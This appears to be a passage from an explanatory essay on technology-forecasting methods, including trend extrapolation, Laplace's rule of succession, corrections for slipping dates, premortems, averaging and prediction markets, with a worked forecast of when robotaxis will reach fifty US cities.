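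Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Starting from past dates, they fitted a trend to the previous five years of cost changes and compared the resulting forecasts with what followed. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for that widens the two-thirds range in the example to between 14% and 95% of today's cost.

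The forecasts showed no significant bias up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though there were fewer data. The test excluded thirteen technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies to exclude, so the test makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

Some forecasters relate cost to the total number of units produced instead of to time, but this does little to protect against a bad trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

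A smooth trend is useless for forecasting a milestone it doesn't track. Ernst Dickmanns put the arrival of sufficient computing power at about 2010, ten years before the first public driverless service. The same problem can also arise within a working business. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in and around five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). All five already had the service, so the expansion didn't increase the number of cities served.

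### Long waits and dates that keep moving

Sometimes the only data are years of failure. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely. After *n* years without success, it gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next year, and for the next *k* years

*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1).

The rule's estimate depends heavily on when the counting starts. Nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station. Counting from Homi Bhabha's forecast in 1955 gives 71 years of failure and a 22% chance of success in the next twenty years. Counting from the laboratory success of December 2022 gives four years of failure and an 80% chance. The rule provides no way to choose between these starting dates. It also gives any new project a 50% chance of success in its first year, which would be absurd for fusion. It works best as a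 rough check after a long wait, when people have been trying at a fairly steady rate.

A date that keeps moving contains more information. Suppose a company says its product is two years away, and a year later says it is 1.8 years away. The date has slipped by *s* = 0.8 years in one calendar year, so a year of waiting brought the product only 0.2 years closer. If that continues, *R* years remaining will really take

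*R* / (1 − *s*),

which is 2/0.2, or ten years. If *s* is 1, the product stays two years away forever.

The formula assumes a constant slip rate, and its result is very sensitive to *s* when *s* is close to 1. Suppose we treat Elon Musk's forecasts of complete autonomy (December 2015) and a million robotaxis (April 2019) as the same milestone. Over those 3.3 years, his date slipped three years, from the end of 2017 to the end of 2020, so the formula turns the 1.7 years remaining in April 2019 into about 17. By January 2021 he expected better-than-human driving that year, which makes the slip four years in 5.1 and the corrected date mid-2025. That was still too early for complete autonomy, but both estimates were better than taking his latest date at face value.

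### Breaking up the job, imagining failure and asking other people

Listing the parts of a job often gives a longer and better estimate, as long as the forecaster remembers the awkward parts. Forsyth and Burt (2008) found that people allowed more time in total when they estimated the parts separately. In a study of seven teams of software professionals, Jørgensen (2004) found that estimates built from parts were more accurate, unless the team remembered a very similar project.

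The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that this reduced people's confidence in a plan more than ordinary criticism did. But lower confidence doesn't necessarily make a predicted date more accurate. When Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) asked people to imagine pessimistic scenarios for their own work, the participants largely ignored those scenarios in predicting when they would finish. A team that holds a premortem should probably estimate how likely each problem is and how long it would delay the work, or the list may not change the team's forecast.

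Averaging several forecasts reduces the errors that the forecasters don't share. If each of *n* forecasts has error variance *σ*², and *ρ* is the correlation between any two errors, the variance of the average is

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

In a review of thirty comparisons, mostly in business and economics, Armstrong (2001) found that averaging forecasts cut errors by about 12%. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of four years and a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the standard deviation to 3.0 years, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 2.8. Averaging does not correct for an obstacle that every forecaster overlooked.

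Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, are another way to combine opinions. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets inside companies such as Google and Ford and found that the markets' forecasts could beat those of the companies' experts, with squared errors up to 25% smaller. Markets are less suitable for distant events, because traders' money is tied up until the contract settles. If money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 in ten years is worth only 55 cents to someone who is 90% sure of winning. Page and Clemen (2013) found that prices were well calibrated for near-term events but biased towards 50% for more distant ones.

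Forecasters also improve with training. In tournaments run by an American intelligence research agency, about an hour's instruction, including how to use reference classes, improved accuracy by 6 to 11% (Chang and colleagues, 2016). Most of the tournament questions had answers within a year. The evidence for long-range forecasts is limited and mixed. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored political forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would seek nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Neither question is about technology. Even the best trained forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress.

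### A worked forecast: robotaxis in fifty cities

The milestone is reached when members of the public can ride in a car with no driver or employee inside in fifty of the hundred largest American metropolitan areas. A city counts from the day the first invited riders can use the service, even if staff elsewhere advise the cars. Rodney Brooks expected a similar event no earlier than 2028. The count starts at 15 (Compton's 14 cities plus Las Vegas). Counting only services open to everyone would delay the date by some months.

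**Reference class.** Waymo added ten cities in 2026. An optimistic planner might expect it to add fifteen a year from now on and reach its fiftieth in about 2.3 years, around April 2029. If opening a city is like ordinary civil engineering, adding the Treasury's 20% uplift to those 2.3 years gives October 2029. If it is more like developing new equipment, perhaps because of snow, the 54% uplift gives August 2030.

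From the end of 2020 to the end of 2026, Waymo's year-end city totals were 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 15, assuming no more launches this December. The logarithm of the total rose by an average of 0.45 a year, or 57% growth, with a standard deviation of 0.42. If that trend continues, the even-odds date is August 2029. Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on costs rather than cities, so it gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty. Growth can't stay exponential for long, because the list has only a hundred places. If Waymo instead added ten cities a year, the date would be mid-2030.

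A forecaster can correct an estimate for the rate at which earlier forecasts slipped. Between early 2016 and mid-2023, Paul Christiano's date for ten cities moved from July 2023 to January 2026, or about 0.34 years per year. At that rate, the planner's 2.3 years become 3.5, which gives mid-2030. But after 2023 his date was wrong by only a month or two, and a slip that small gives mid-2029. This correction and the Treasury's uplift address the same optimism, so a forecaster should not apply both.

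The resulting dates all fall between mid-2029 and August 2030. Their agreement is weaker than it looks, because most of the dates depend on Waymo's excellent performance in 2026 and assume that nothing stops the expansion. The last column below is a judgement that allows for this.

| Fifty cities by the end of | New cities needed per year | Trend alone | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 35 | 8% | 2% |
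| 2028 | 17.5 | 34% | 15% |
| 2029 | 12 | 56% | 40% |
| 2030 | 9 | 70% | 60% |
| 2032 | 6 | 82% | 78% |
| 2035 | 4 | 89% | 88% |

The early probabilities are well below those implied by the trend because Waymo has never opened more than ten cities in a year, and each one needs cars, depots and staff. Signs of a launch also appear some weeks ahead. *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported on 8 July that Waymo would take its human supervisors out of the cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, and three of those cities had public riders by 1 September. The later probabilities allow for a serious crash or a loss of funding, like those that ended Cruise. They would be even lower if Tesla and Zoox could not add cities that Waymo had missed.

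### Dates that are too late

Uplifts make a forecast worse if it is already too pessimistic. The cost of solar power fell as much in the ten years to 2020 as it would have in about 62 years at the rate the energy models projected in 2010. Adding the Treasury's 54% uplift would have lengthened the 62 years to 95.

The trend method would have done much better than the models. Solar modules had become cheaper by about 10% a year since 1980, the same rate as in the example with ten years of data. In that example, the method gave a two-thirds chance that the cost after ten years would be between 19% and 72% of the original. The cost of solar power systems actually fell to about 20% of the original, while the models' average projection was 77%.

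The slip correction also applies when a forecast date moves earlier. If the date moves half a year earlier every calendar year, *s* is −0.5, and ten years remaining become 10/1.5, or 6.7. A team can also reverse the premortem by imagining that the technology arrived in half the expected time and asking how. For robotaxis, one answer might be that a second company expanded as fast as Waymo.

Extrapolating a trend can also make a forecast too cautious. At the end of 2025, the same calculation would have forecast seven robotaxi cities for the end of 2026, with only about a 4% chance of fifteen or more. Anyone who had also counted the five launches Waymo had already announced would have expected at least ten.

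The forecast for fifty cities needs the same kind of checking. The trend implies about 24 cities at the end of 2027. If the count is 35 instead, the date by which there is an even chance of reaching fifty would move from August 2029 to about September 2028. If the count is 18, that date would move to mid-2030.
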